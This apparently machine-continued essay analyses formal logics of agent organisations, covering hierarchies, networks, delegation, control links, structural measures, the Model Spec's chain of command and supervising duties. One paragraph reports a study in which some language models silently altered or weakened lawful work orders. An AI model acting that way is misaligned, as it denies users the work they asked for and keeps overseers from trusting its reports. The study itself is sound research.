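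Steps 2 and 3 use the operator E, which is too strong for a liberalised market. Dignum and Dignum say the links between the roles allow the parties to negotiate service contracts. But if the trader sees to it that the shipper is in charge, the shipper is in charge in every possible next world, so it can't decline. H, the operator for attempts, would fit better, because the shipper could then influence a transition on which it doesn't take the job.

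The run also assumes that the trader knows who is capable of what. Dignum and Dignum note that without this knowledge, the market would probably have to find the right distribution of tasks by exhaustive trial and error.

During the run, the trader hands out tasks to the others, as the monopolist used to. But the shipper or the local transport manager could have started a similar run instead, whereas in the old market only the monopolist could. The definition of a hierarchy doesn't capture this difference because it requires only that some suitable group of managers exists, not that they have one-way authority over the others.

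### Conditions that are empty or impossible

N3 does not ensure that the roles in a network can delegate to one another, as it is supposed to, because every role in LAO can make demands on itself and so satisfies N3 without a link to any other role. Suppose a charity has a treasurer in charge of the accounts and a gardener in charge of the grounds, and neither can ask the other for anything. By the definition, the charity is a network. It is even a team, because a team requires only that every existing link run both ways. The problem goes back to the 2007 version, in which Dignum and Dignum required a chain of dependency from each agent to some agent, and defined chains so that every agent has one to itself.

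The same property, by contrast, makes flat hierarchies impossible. In a flat hierarchy, no role except the manager can make demands on any role, including itself. The trader in the old gas market can make demands on itself, so the market isn't flat, although Dignum and Dignum list only three links for it, all from the monopolist. For the same reason, no organisation with two or more roles can be flat, and every hierarchy has at least two.

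The 2007 version has no such clause. It requires only that the single manager can make demands on everyone. Because the relation is transitive, the general in an army with one general and ten ranks can make demands on every private, so the army counts as flat. The later clause excludes the army, but it also excludes every other organisation.

### Repairing the definitions

Dignum and Dignum don't propose any of the following repairs. The simplest is to change N3 to require that every role can make demands on some *other* role. The charity is then not a network. Likewise, only the manager in a flat hierarchy should be able to make demands on a role other than itself. The old gas market then counts as flat and the army doesn't.

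The repaired N3 has a consequence for the relation ≤. Antisymmetry, which a partial order requires, would rule out any team with a link between two distinct roles. It would in fact rule out every repaired network, because such a network always contains two roles that can make demands on each other:

1. Start from any role and move to a different role on which it can make demands. The repaired N3 guarantees that there is one.
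2. Keep moving in this way. The number of roles is finite, so the sequence must return to a role r that it has already visited.
3. Let q be the role that came straight after r. Then r can make demands on q, and by transitivity along the rest of the sequence, q can make demands on r.

The relation therefore has to be a preorder in every repaired network, as it does in the liberalised gas market.

The repaired N3 still doesn't guarantee that the whole organisation is connected. For example, four roles in two pairs, with mutual demands within each pair and no links between the pairs, count as both a network and a team. If we want to exclude such cases, we can also require that every role be reachable from every other by following links in either direction.

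Separating hierarchies from networks takes two more changes. The first is to make H3 require the strict part of the relation, written m < r, which means that m can make demands on r but r can't make demands on m. The liberalised gas market is then no longer a hierarchy, because all its demands are mutual. But an organisation can still be both a hierarchy and a network. Suppose an editor-in-chief can make demands on two section editors, who can make demands on each other but not on the editor-in-chief, and all three are in charge of publishing the newspaper. The newspaper is a hierarchy because m < r holds between the editor-in-chief and each section editor. It is also a network because every role is in charge of the organisational objective and can make demands on another role.

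The remaining overlap disappears if we also require a hierarchy to have at least one role that is in charge of no organisational objective. N1 requires every role in a network to be in charge of one, so no organisation can be both. We still need the strict relation. Suppose the three roles of the liberalised market keep their mutual links, but only the trader is in charge of providing gas. Without the strict relation, the market would be a hierarchy under the trader, even though the shipper can make demands on the trader. With it, the market is neither a hierarchy nor a network.

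These are the repaired definitions:

- An organisation is a hierarchy if there is a group of managers who are each in charge of an organisational objective and together cover all of them, every other role has a manager who strictly commands it, and at least one role is in charge of no organisational objective.
- An organisation is a network if every role is in charge of an organisational objective, every organisational objective has a role in charge of it, and every role can make demands on another role.

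Many organisations are neither hierarchies nor networks. If the old gas market had kept its chain of command but had put all four roles in charge of providing gas, it wouldn't be a hierarchy, because every role would be in charge of an organisational objective. It wouldn't be a network either, because the trader has nobody to delegate to. Such gaps aren't a defect if Burns and Stalker were right to treat their two systems of management as ends of a scale. It is more doubtful to exclude an organisation with two co-chairs who command each other, only one of whom is in charge of an objective. The other co-chair isn't a manager by H1, and no manager strictly commands it, so the organisation isn't a hierarchy.

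### Delegation can change the type

The repaired definition requires that some role lack an organisational objective, so a hierarchy can stop being one by delegating objectives downward, which is what hierarchies are for. In the old market, LAO's rule allows the monopolist to put each of the other roles in charge of providing gas. Every role is then in charge of the organisational objective, and the market no longer counts as a hierarchy.

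The original definition has the same problem if charge passes completely from one role to another. Suppose the monopolist puts the trader in charge of providing gas and is no longer in charge itself. The trader is now the only possible manager but can't make demands on the monopolist, so H3 fails. Because the conditions must hold in every world, a single possible handover of this kind would mean the market was never a hierarchy.

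We can avoid both problems by judging an organisation's type from the original assignment, meaning the objectives the organisation itself gave each role. LAO doesn't record this separately. Its function Obj lists the objectives each role is in charge of in a given world, whether they came from the organisation or from a superior. A second function could record the original assignment, which would change when the organisation is redesigned but not when someone delegates.

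Dignum and Dignum's earlier model of the gas market, from 2006, shows how much this choice matters. It represents liberalisation as a series of changes in which all four agents leave and a new trader, shipper and local transport manager arrive, each able to create links to the others. The new market starts with no links, and at least one agent is responsible for the objective of buying gas, transporting it and making it flow locally. In the example, the local transport manager takes the lead by creating links to the other two agents, making the trader responsible for buying gas and the shipper for transporting it, and handling local flow itself.

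Suppose only the local transport manager was responsible at the start. If we apply LAO's original definitions of the two types to the agents and judge by who is responsible at each moment, the market goes through three stages:

1. Before there are any links, it is neither a hierarchy nor a network.
2. Once the links exist, it is a hierarchy with the local transport manager in command.
3. Once the tasks have been handed out, it is also a network, because each agent is responsible for part of the objective.

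Under the original assignment and the repaired definitions, the organisation becomes a hierarchy when the links appear and stays one. This description is better because the trader and the shipper never gain the power to delegate anything.

If we also define the type at a given world instead of for all worlds at once, we can say that the gas market was a hierarchy until liberalisation and a network afterwards. If the repaired conditions had to hold in every world, a model containing both the old market and the liberalised one would describe an organisation of neither type.

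### Hierarchy as a way of coordinating

Before they developed LAO, Dignum and Dignum (2005) drew the distinction differently in *Task and Social Coordination in Agent Organizations*. They argued that a tree-shaped organisation isn't necessarily hierarchical, because a role at the top might offer tasks to its subordinates instead of giving orders. In their account, whether an organisation is hierarchical depends on how objectives pass along its links. They distinguished three ways this can happen and illustrated them with the chair of a conference's programme committee, who depends on the committee's members to review papers.

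| Kind of dependency | Who can make the request | Result in the committee |
|---|---|---|
| hierarchy | the role that depends on the other | the chair assigns a paper, and the member has to review it |
| market | the role that would do the work | a member asks for a paper, and the chair has to let the member review it |
| network | either role | either the chair or the member can start, and the other is then bound |

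These results depend on two relations between agents, power and authorisation. An agent with power over another can force it to achieve something, and an agent with authorisation has the other's agreement to such requests. Power comes from the structure of the organisation and is mostly fixed, whereas agents can create authorisation by negotiating. Power implies authorisation, and an authorised request creates an obligation. An unauthorised request creates no obligation, although the other agent may agree to it out of what Dignum and Dignum call charity.

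The formal rule for markets is stronger than its description, in which the chair decides whether to give a member the paper and which member gets it. Under the formal rule, a member's request is enough to oblige the chair to give them the paper. If two members ask for a paper that needs only one review, the chair is obliged to give it to both. A weaker rule, requiring the chair only to consider each request, would match the description.

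The account also has the same difficulty with partial orders as LAO. Dignum and Dignum require the dependency graph to be partially ordered so that it has no cycles, but they also treat links in a network as symmetric, and a symmetric link between two roles is a cycle.

LAO doesn't separate these three kinds of dependency. Its relation ≤ holds when one role can "request or demand" a result from another, so a chair who assigns papers and a chair who lets members choose them may have the same links. LAO therefore has no definition of a market. The 2005 account does classify links, but regardless of which roles are in charge of the organisation's objectives. We could combine the two by labelling each link in LAO as a demand or a request, and using only the demand links to test for a hierarchy.

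The idea of classifying organisations by how their members deal with one another comes from economics. As Dignum and Dignum report, Oliver Williamson argued that hierarchies suit dealings that are uncertain, need specialised investment or invite opportunism, because controlling them is worth the trouble, while markets suit simple one-off exchanges. Walter Powell added networks, whose members stay independent but invest in lasting relationships. By this standard, how we classify the liberalised gas market would depend on whether the parties sign long-term agreements or buy each shipment at the going price. LAO's model of the market doesn't include this information.

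### Hierarchy as a shape

Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, describe a hierarchy primarily as a tree. Agents higher in the tree have a wider view than those below them. Information travels up the tree and control down it. In the strictest form, agents interact only with those directly above or below them.

LAO's definition is looser, because it requires neither a single top nor a single superior for each role. Two managers who each command their own staff, with no link between the groups, form one hierarchy in LAO if together they are in charge of all the objectives. The same is true if both managers command the same staff. Horling and Lesser treat this second case as a separate type, the matrix organisation, in which an agent may receive conflicting instructions and needs some way of ranking them. LAO's definition is stricter in one respect,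 since a tree isn't a hierarchy unless the roles in charge of the organisational objectives command the rest.

The two approaches lead to opposite conclusions about the contract net, a procedure that Reid Smith devised in 1980 for distributing tasks. An agent with a task announces it, other agents bid, and the first agent chooses a winner. The winner may then divide its task and announce the parts in the same way. Horling and Lesser count this as a way of forming a hierarchy, because repeated contracts produce a tree of contractors. Dignum and Dignum use the same procedure as their example of a tree that isn't run hierarchically, because no one has to bid.

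Both descriptions are accurate. The tree of contracts records who has delegated to whom for one task, while LAO's relation records who could delegate to whom. If any agent can announce a task to any other, that relation holds in both directions between every pair of agents, whatever tree a particular task produces. The trader's run in the liberalised gas market also produces a small tree, with the trader at the top.

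Horling and Lesser also use "team" and "network" differently from Dignum and Dignum. In the survey, a team is a group of agents that have agreed to pursue a common goal, however they interact. In LAO, a team needs only mutual links, not a common goal, so each member may be in charge of a different objective. A network organisation in the survey is a sparsely connected graph in which agents interact as their roles require, without an overall design principle. LAO has trouble representing sparse networks because its relation is transitive. If four departments stand in a ring and each can make demands only on the next, transitivity adds all the missing links and makes the ring a fully connected network.

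The survey covers nine basic types of organisation and combinations of them, but Horling and Lesser acknowledge that the types are not sharply separated. They mostly describe the extreme form of each type, and note that researchers often break a type's rules to make it more useful. A definition such as LAO's gives up some of this variety so that everyone who applies it to the same model reaches the same answer.

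### Three small cases

A programme committee's organisational objective might be a finished conference programme. The chair is in charge of the programme. The members are in charge only of reviews, and they choose which papers to review by bidding. The chair depends on the members for reviews and they can't make demands on the chair, so the committee is a hierarchy in LAO, even though nobody gives orders. It is a market when classified by kind of coordination.

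A second case adapts the 2007 paper's military exercise, in which Dignum and Dignum group four rescue and mine-clearing units either by function, under a rescue commander and a mine-clearing commander, or by location, under two base commanders. If both arrangements are in force at once, each unit has two superiors, one for its function and one for its base. This is a hierarchy with four managers in LAO if each commander is in charge of a mission and the units are in charge of none. In Horling and Lesser's terms, it is a matrix organisation.

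In the third case, an AI model acting as orchestrator receives a user's request for a market report. It gives the research, calculations and drafting to three worker models, which must accept their tasks and can't delegate them. The organisational objective is the finished report, and only the orchestrator is in charge of it. The table compares the three cases with the two gas markets.

| Organisation | LAO's definitions | Repaired definitions | Kind of coordination | Shape |
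|---|---|---|---|---|
| old gas market | hierarchy | flat hierarchy | hierarchy | tree |
| liberalised gas market | hierarchy and network | fully connected network | network | every role linked to every other |
| programme committee with bidding | hierarchy | flat hierarchy | market | tree |
| exercise with two lines of command | hierarchy | hierarchy | hierarchy | matrix |
| AI orchestrator with workers | hierarchy | flat hierarchy | hierarchy | tree |

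If the workers in the AI team can ask the orchestrator for missing information, the team stops being a hierarchy under the repaired definition. LAO's relation covers requests as well as demands, so each worker has a link back to the orchestrator, and the orchestrator no longer strictly commands anyone. This result is wrong, because asking a question gives a worker no authority. That is a practical reason to count only demands as command.

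Suppose instead that the developer puts every model in charge of the finished report and lets each one delegate work to any other. The team is then a fully connected network, with the same structure as the liberalised gas market, even if one model hands out all the work in practice.

A model's instructions can leave it unclear which of these teams a developer has built. For example, an orchestrator may copy the user's whole request into each worker's instructions to provide context. If this only informs the workers, the team remains a hierarchy. If it also makes each worker answerable for the whole report, every role is in charge of the organisational objective, so the team is not a hierarchy under the repaired definition. It is not a network either unless the workers can delegate. To determine which type of organisation the team is, the developer has to state which objectives each model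 is in charge of, separately from what the model has been told.

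## Is one relation enough to describe a chain of command?

LAO's single relation between roles covers both orders and questions, which is why a worker model that can ask the orchestrator for information ends up looking like the orchestrator's equal. Grossi and colleagues avoid this by giving an organisation three relations:

- Power(r, s): the agent in role r can delegate goals to the agent in role s.
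- Coordination(r, s): the agent in role r can pass on what it knows to the agent in role s.
- Control(r, s): the agent in role r monitors the agent in role s and has to step in after a failure.

"Control" here means supervision, not the ability to make something true or false. No role has any of these links to itself. In the AI team, the orchestrator has power over the workers, and the workers have coordination links to the orchestrator, so a worker can ask a question without gaining authority.

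### What each link adds

The logic has operators for an agent's goals (G), knowledge (K) and obligations (O). The expression [α]φ means that φ is necessarily true after action α. In the table, α is some action of b's that brings about φ. Agents can delegate, inform and monitor without any links between their roles, but these acts then achieve little.

| Act | What it requires | Effect without a link | What the link adds |
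|---|---|---|---|
| a delegates φ to b | φ is one of a's goals | none | power: b has an obligation to bring about φ |
| a informs b that φ | a knows that φ | none guaranteed | coordination: b knows that φ |
| a monitors whether b has done α | nothing | a knows whether b has done α | control: if φ is false, a has an obligation to bring about φ |

If a controls b and knows that b has an obligation to bring about φ, then a also has an obligation to monitor b.

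Grossi and colleagues call the effect of power a "your wish is my command" principle. The name is too strong, because the recipient acquires an obligation but may still violate it. LAO, by contrast, assumes that a role in charge of something will eventually act.

Current AI models sometimes depart from their instructions without saying so. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 language models on 145 clear and lawful work orders each, such as drafting negotiated payment terms, and counted how often a model altered or weakened the instructions without flagging the change. Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 42.8% of the orders and Claude Fable 5.2 for 29.7%, while the other 13 models averaged 5.8%. The orders were those of a business user, so the rates may differ when another model gives the order. Because the changes were not flagged, whoever gave the order could discover them only by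 checking the work, which is the purpose of a control link.

### A derivation in ten lines

Grossi and colleagues derive what follows from the simplest arrangement that has all three links. In terms of the pumping station, the supervisor (s) has power and coordination links to the technician (t), and an inspector (i) has a control link to the technician. Let p mean that the valve is open. The supervisor delegates p to the technician (del) and informs the technician of the resulting obligation (inf). The inspector then monitors whether the technician has opened the valve (mon).

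| Line | Formula | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the three links hold; p is a goal of s; if t does the opening, p results | assumption |
| 2 | [del]Oₜp | effect of power |
| 3 | [del]KₛOₜp | line 2; agents know the effects of their own organisational acts |
| 4 | [inf]KₜOₜp | effect of coordination |
| 5 | [del][inf]KₜOₜp | line 4 still holds after the delegation |
| 6 | [mon](¬p → Oᵢp) | effect of control |
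| 7 | [mon]Kᵢ(¬p → Oᵢp) | line 6; agents know the effects of their own organisational acts |
| 8 | [del][inf][mon]Kᵢ(¬p → Oᵢp) | line 7 still holds after the first two acts |
| 9 | [del][inf][mon](Kᵢ¬p → KᵢOᵢp) | line 8; agents know what follows from what they know |
| 10 | [del][inf][mon]((Kᵢ¬p → KᵢOᵢp) ∧ Oₜp ∧ KₜOₜp) | line 9, with the technician's obligation carried over |

The last line means that after all three acts, the technician is obliged to open the valve and knows it. If the inspector knows that the valve is still shut, the inspector also knows that opening it is now the inspector's job. Line 3 matters because the supervisor can inform the technician only of what the supervisor knows.

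The derivation needs some help in four places:

- In line 4, the supervisor informs the technician about an obligation, but the definitions cover only informing about plain facts such as p. They have to be extended to obligations. Extending them to every sentence would go too far, because nobody can come to know "the valve is open and you don't know it" by being told.
- Line 8 assumes that the technician's action would still open the valve after the first two acts. Line 1 assumes this only for the start.
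- Line 10 assumes that the technician's obligation survives the monitoring. The definitions guarantee only that plain facts survive it, so we have to add a rule that informing and monitoring leave the technician's obligation, and the technician's knowledge of it, in place.
- Monitoring tells the inspector whether the technician did the opening, not whether the valve is open. The inspector may have to look at the valve as well before line 10 has any practical effect.

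With the first three of these added, the ten lines are valid. They still don't guarantee an open valve, since both the technician and the inspector may neglect their obligations.

### Sound organisations

The derivation suggests what a designer should provide wherever one role can delegate to another. Grossi and colleagues call an organisation sound if, whenever role r has power over role s,

- there is a path of coordination links from r to s, and
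- some role, which may be r itself, has a control link to s.

The coordination condition serves the principle that agents should know their obligations, and the control condition serves the principle that every objective should have some agent pursuing it. Grossi and colleagues accept that no structure can fully guarantee the second principle, because the controller may fail too. Each further level of control that a designer adds makes neglect less likely but doesn't rule it out.

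An organisation can meet both conditions and still have a controller who never learns that there is anything to monitor. The inspector's duty to monitor arises only if the inspector knows of the technician's obligation, and the definition doesn't require anyone to have a coordination link to the inspector. We can fix this by also requiring a coordination path from r to the controller, unless r is the controller.

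The definition also applies to roles, regardless of who plays them. If the same person is both technician and inspector, the station still counts as sound, but the control link between the two roles has no effect because such links work only between different agents. A designer therefore has to check soundness again whenever someone takes on a second role.

### One superior or several

With power separated from the other links, Grossi and colleagues can restate some principles of management as properties of the power relation:

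| Principle | Property of the power relation |
|---|---|
| unity of command | there is exactly one source |
| scalar principle (the organisation is a pyramid) | there is exactly one source, and power is intransitive |
| unambiguous chain of command | every role except the source has indegree one |

In management writing since Henri Fayol, "unity of command" has usually meant that each worker has one superior, a property listed in the table as an unambiguous chain. Designers who use the phrase should therefore say which property they mean.

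The condition for a pyramid is too weak. Suppose a director has power over two department heads, who share a clerk, and the director has no direct power over the clerk. There is one source and power is intransitive, yet the clerk has two superiors. To get a tree, we need a single source and an indegree of one for every other role:

1. No role has power over the source. If role x did, x could reach every other role through the source, so x would be a source too.
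2. Every other role has exactly one superior.
3. There is a path from the source to each role, so going from superior to superior always leads back up to the source. The relation is therefore a tree.

Such a tree can't be transitive if it has more than two levels, because transitivity gives some roles extra superiors, as it did for the clerk in the first example. In LAO, a bottom role in a ten-level organisation can therefore receive tasks directly from nine others. Grossi and colleagues regard this as a drawback, but they also see a use for multiple superiors, since a chain of command with more than one route can survive the loss of a member.

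Intransitive power also has a weakness in their logic. A department head who receives a task from the director has an obligation, but can delegate the task to the clerk only if it is also one of the head's goals. Grossi and colleagues say informally that an agent has to adopt such a task as a goal, but their definitions don't ensure this. A department head who ignores the obligation therefore blocks the chain, whereas in LAO the director could delegate directly to the clerk.

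It is better to record direct power and derive the rest. LAO's relation is easy to compute from direct power, because r ≤ q holds if r and q are the same role or there is a path of power links from r to q. But direct power can't be recovered from LAO's relation, which is the same whether the director may give the clerk orders directly or must go through the department head.

### Which order counts?

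Having several superiors does less harm when someone can settle their disputes. Grossi and colleagues cite *Organizations as Semilattices*, a 1967 article by the sociologist Morris Friedell, for an early formal description of conflicts of authority. A semilattice, in this setting, is a partial order in which any two members have a lowest common superior, where a member counts as its own superior. If a director and a department head under the director give a clerk conflicting orders, their lowest common superior is the director.

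In the military exercise with two lines of command, the rescue commander and the commander of a base may give the same unit conflicting orders, and nobody commands both of them. The command structure is therefore not a semilattice. It becomes one if a general commands all four commanders. Each unit still has two immediate superiors, but the general can settle a conflict between any two commanders.

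Grossi and colleagues discuss conflicts of authority informally, but their logic can't describe one that lasts. Suppose the rescue commander orders a unit to move out and the base commander then orders it to stay. The second order obliges the unit to stay, and because the logic doesn't allow contradictory obligations, the obligation to move out disappears. The latest order always prevails, even when a private with a power link to the unit countermands a general. If we added a rule that old obligations survive new orders, the base commander couldn't give the second order at all. To represent the dispute, the logic would have to allow conflicting obligations, as Carmo does, or record which superior outranks which.

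### Putting numbers on structure

Grossi, Dignum and colleagues (2006), in *Structural Aspects of the Evaluation of Agent Organizations*, went on to measure the three relations. Their formulas apply to one kind of link at a time. Let n be the number of roles with at least one link of that kind, and L the number of such links. The values for the two gas markets are calculated with LAO's relation as power and without each role's link to itself.

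| Measure | Formula | Old market (n = 4, L = 3) | Liberalised market (n = 3, L = 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness: share of possible links that exist | L / n(n − 1) | 1/4 | 1 |
| Connectedness: absence of separate fragments | 1 − D / n(n − 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Economy: absence of surplus links | 1 − (L − (n − 1)) / (n(n − 1) − (n − 1)) | 1 | 0 |
| Unilaterality: share of links that run one way only | 1 − S / L | 1 | 0 |
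| Univocity: share of roles with at most one incoming link | U / n | 1 | 0 |

D is the number of ordered pairs of roles with no path between them, even if we ignore the direction of the links. S is the number of links that also exist in reverse. U is the number of roles with at most one incoming link.

Overlap compares two kinds of link. The overlap of coordination with power is the number of pairs linked by both relations divided by the number of power links. LAO gives the gas markets only one relation, so we have to assume a second to compute an overlap. Suppose that in the old market the monopolist informs the other three roles and they report back, which makes six coordination links. All three power links are then also coordination links, so the overlap of coordination with power is 3/3 = 1. Only three of the six coordination links are also power links, so the overlap of power with coordination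 is 3/6 = 1/2.

Because n excludes roles with no links, a serious fault may not lower connectedness. If the monopolist loses its power over the local transport manager, that manager is no longer counted, and the power structure of the old market still has a connectedness of 1. Counting all four roles gives 1/2, which better describes a market in which nobody can direct local transport.

### The eight-role example, recomputed

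Grossi and colleagues illustrate the measures with an organisation of eight roles, a to h, made of two parts:

- In part A, a has power over b and c, and e has power over d. Role d monitors b and c, and e monitors a. Roles a, b and c can all inform one another, and e can inform d.
- In part B, f has power over g and h, informs them and monitors them.

Roles a and f can inform each other, and this is the only connection between the parts. There are 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs of roles.

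| Measure | Power (5 links) | Coordination (11 links) | Control (5 links) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 5/56 | 11/56 | 5/56 |
| Connectedness | 14/56 | 32/56 (printed as 31/56) | 14/56 (printed as 26/56) |
| Economy | 51/49 | 45/49 | 51/49 |
| Unilaterality | 1 | 3/11 | 1 |
| Univocity | 1 | 5/8 | 1 |

The coordination links join a, b, c, f, g and h into one fragment and d and e into another, which makes 6 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 32 connected ordered pairs. The printed 31 can't be right, because a pair connected in one order is also connected in the other, so the total must be even. The printed 26 for control would be correct if the links connected all five roles of part A, but that takes at least four links and part A has only three control links. For a similar reason, the connectedness of power within part A is 2/5, not the printed 7/10.

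Some overlaps are also wrong, because the printed list of coordination links leaves out the two between a and f, although the text describes them and most of the figures for coordination include them. The overlap of power with coordination is 5/11, not 5/9, and that of control with coordination is 2/11, not 2/9. An economy above 1, as for power and control, means a relation has too few links to connect everyone. Eight roles need at least seven links, and these relations have five.

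The example is unsound with or without the corrections, because role e can delegate to d but nobody monitors d. Adding a control link to d would make the organisation sound by the published definition, but not by the repaired one. Role a can delegate to b and c, whose controller, d, receives information only from e, and e receives none from anybody. Grossi and colleagues praise part A for giving power and control to different roles, which makes it harder for managers and controllers to collude. Here, though, the separation leaves the controllers with no channel for learning what a has asked b and c to do.

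### Robustness, flexibility and efficiency

Grossi and colleagues then connect the measures to three qualities that people want in organisations. A robust organisation keeps working when parts of it fail, a flexible one copes with new tasks, and an efficient one uses few resources. These are some of the values they recommend. A dash means they make no recommendation.

| Measure | Robust | Flexible | Efficient |
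|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness of coordination | 1 | 1 | – |
| Economy of coordination | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Completeness of power | – | 0 | – |
| Connectedness of power | – | 0 | 1 |
| Univocity of power | 0 | – | 1 |
| Overlap of coordination with power | 1 | – | 1 |

The reasoning is informal but mostly plausible. If two roles can delegate to the technician, work can continue when one of them is vacant. If everyone can inform everyone else, news of an unfamiliar task is more likely to reach somebody who can do it. A fixed pattern of delegation makes this harder, because a manager who doesn't understand a new task may not know whom to give it to, even when a subordinate could do it. But links take time and attention, and a tree connects every role with the fewest links.

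No organisation can have all the recommended values at once. For coordination, this is a matter of arithmetic. If C is completeness, then L = C × n(n − 1), and putting this into the formula for economy gives

economy = n(1 − C) / (n − 1).

For a fixed number of roles, economy therefore depends only on completeness, and falls as completeness rises. A fully complete structure has an economy of 0, and a structure with an economy of 1 has a completeness of only 1/n. The conflict between efficiency and the other two qualities follows from using these two measures to represent them, whether or not the conflict occurs in real organisations.

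An organisation that is as robust as possible on the univocity measure scores 0, which means that every role, even at the top, has at least two superiors. It therefore has no unity of command. With n roles, it also needs at least 2n power links, whereas flexibility requires as few as possible. No organisation with power links can be fully flexible, since a single link makes both completeness and connectedness greater than 0.

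Grossi and colleagues suggest looking for a compromise in which no measure can improve without making another worse. They think this suits an organisation that can't adapt its structure to a changing environment. But improving completeness always makes economy worse, and vice versa, so this criterion doesn't narrow the choice between them, and the designer still has to decide how much each matters.

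More importantly, they argue for the connections between structure and performance but didn't run organisations with different structures and record how often each recovered from a failure or how long each took to do a new task. *Evaluating organizational configurations* (Penserini, Dignum and colleagues, 2009) develops a graph-based method for the same purpose and validates it on a crisis-management scenario, but one scenario can't establish that the connections hold in general.

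How flexible the liberalised gas market appears depends on how its links are interpreted. Dignum and Dignum consider it more flexible than the old market. If the links are power links, liberalisation raises the completeness of power from 1/4 to 1, which by these measures makes the market less flexible. If they are coordination links, through which the parties negotiate contracts, the market has complete coordination and no power structure, which is the most flexible arrangement possible. LAO's relation is compatible with both readings, so we can't tell from its model of the market which verdict is correct.

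### The Model Spec's chain of command

"Chain of command" has another meaning in OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its AI models should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are:

- root: fixed rules, which come only from the Model Spec itself;
- system: rules that OpenAI can vary, for example between products;
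- developer: instructions from a customer who builds an application on the model;
- user: instructions from the person using the application;
- guideline: defaults that the context alone can override.

The model's own earlier messages, the output of its tools and quoted text have no authority unless an instruction that has authority grants it. To decide what to do, the model collects every instruction that might apply. It drops any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, any that a later message at the same level supersedes, and any that seem to be mistakes. It should then follow the rest. If two root principles conflict, it should default to inaction.

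OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the current version of the Model Spec, reorganised around five values, on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the section on faithfulness to human intent now contains an updated chain of command, which explains which instructions apply and how to resolve conflicts. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found the hierarchy "fundamentally unchanged", although a rule about controlling side effects had moved from root to user level.

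This chain of command ranks sources of instructions but doesn't let one source assign tasks to another. Suppose a shop's developer tells the model to discuss only orders and deliveries, and a user asks for help with a tax return. The developer's instruction prevails, but the developer can't give the user a task. OpenAI, the developer and the user each have what Grossi and colleagues call a power link to the model, but they have no power links to one another. With three incoming links, the model has indegree three, so its chain of command is ambiguous by their definition. The levels of authority exist to settle the resulting conflicts.

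The logic does not rank orders, so the latest one always takes precedence. The Spec ranks messages by level and applies that rule only between messages at the same level. We could make the logic match the Spec by ranking the power links and adding a rule that an order creates no obligation if it conflicts with an order from a higher rank.

Transitivity causes trouble for power but is harmless in a ranking. The system level outranks developers and developers outrank users, so the system level also outranks users. This settles one more possible conflict without giving anyone an additional superior.

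In a team of models, the levels of authority can also determine whether one model's words are an order to another. Under the 2025 rules, an instruction has the authority of the message that contains it. If the developer's software puts the orchestrator's request to "check the figures again" into a worker's user message, the worker should treat it as a user's instruction, so the orchestrator has a power link to the worker. If the worker's answer comes back as tool output, it has no authority, even if it contains the same request, so the worker has only a coordination link to the orchestrator. The ranking doesn't determine which worker should check the figures or whether anyone monitors the result, so the developer has to specify those relations separately.

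OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also separates the company's objective from those of the model. It explains that benefiting humanity is a goal of the company, which wants its models to follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal autonomously. In LAO's terms, the model's role is not in charge of the organisational objective, and the company relies on its instructions to connect what the model does with what the company wants.

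According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 version does add one point about delegation, that the model should not get round restrictions by delegating or acting indirectly. The logic of Grossi and colleagues has no such safeguard. An agent can delegate any goal it has, even one that conflicts with its obligations. A supervisor with an obligation to keep the valve shut can therefore order the technician to open it, which obliges the technician to do so. A further axiom would prevent this: an agent can't delegate φ if it has an obligation to keep φ false. The axiom should cover only prohibited results, so that an accountant who may not sign their own expense claims can still ask somebody else to sign them.

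## Who answers for a delegated task that fails?

Suppose a water company puts the supervisor of a pumping station in charge of keeping a tank full. The supervisor sends a technician a text message with an order to open the valve at noon, but the message never arrives and the tank runs dry. We could say that the supervisor was responsible, that the technician was, or that neither was, because "responsible" has at least four meanings:

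- Being in charge means having the task beforehand. The supervisor was in charge of the tank.
- Being the cause means bringing about the failure by an act or omission. The tank ran dry because the technician didn't open the valve.
- Being to blame means failing despite knowing what to do and being able to do it. The technician is not to blame, but the supervisor may be for not checking that the message had arrived.
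- Being accountable means having to answer to someone for the result. The supervisor has to answer to the company.

LAO represents only being in charge. It also has a rule about what happens to a task after a delegate fails.

### The supervising duty

Dignum and Dignum call this rule the supervising duty. In their example, a project leader gives a programmer a module to write. If the programmer fails, perhaps because of illness, the project leader has to take the task back and either do it or give it to someone else. For one supervising role r and one delegate a, the formula is

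(IᵣHₐφ ∧ ◇(Hₐφ ∧ X¬φ)) → Iᵣφ.

It is meant to say that if r has the initiative for getting a to attempt φ, and a attempts φ and fails, then r has the initiative for φ. As printed, however, it requires nothing of anyone:

1. If a attempts φ, then φ is true in at least one possible next world, by the definition of an attempt.
2. In LAO, X¬φ means that φ is false in every possible next world.
3. No world can therefore satisfy both Hₐφ and X¬φ, so the "if" part of the formula is always false.
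4. The formula as a whole is then always true, so even an organisation whose supervisors ignore every failure fulfils the duty.

The repaired rule must check for failure in the world that actually follows the attempt. It should also put the supervisor back in charge of the task, not only return the initiative, because in LAO only a role in charge can delegate. The repaired rule is that if role r has put role q in charge of φ, and an agent playing q attempts φ, then r is in charge of φ in every next world where φ is false. Axiom A25 then gives r the initiative. The rule requires a record of who delegated what to whom, which LAO doesn't include.

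Even the repaired rule doesn't cover a programmer who falls ill before starting, because it applies only after an attempt. We can cover this case by setting a deadline and returning the task to the supervisor if it isn't done by then.

In a chain of three roles, a failed task goes back up one level at a time. Suppose each role is no longer in charge of a task once it has delegated it.

| Step | Event | In charge afterwards |
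|---|---|---|
| 1 | the supervisor delegates the opening of the valve to the technician | technician |
| 2 | the technician delegates it to an apprentice | apprentice |
| 3 | the apprentice tries and fails | technician |
| 4 | the technician tries and fails | supervisor |

After step 3 the supervisor has no duty yet, because the supervisor delegated to the technician, who hasn't tried to open the valve. The technician could also keep giving the job back to the apprentice after each failure, so an organisation may want to limit retries. If both handovers expire at noon, the technician and the supervisor regain the task at the same moment and may get in each other's way, so the technician should set the apprentice an earlier deadline.

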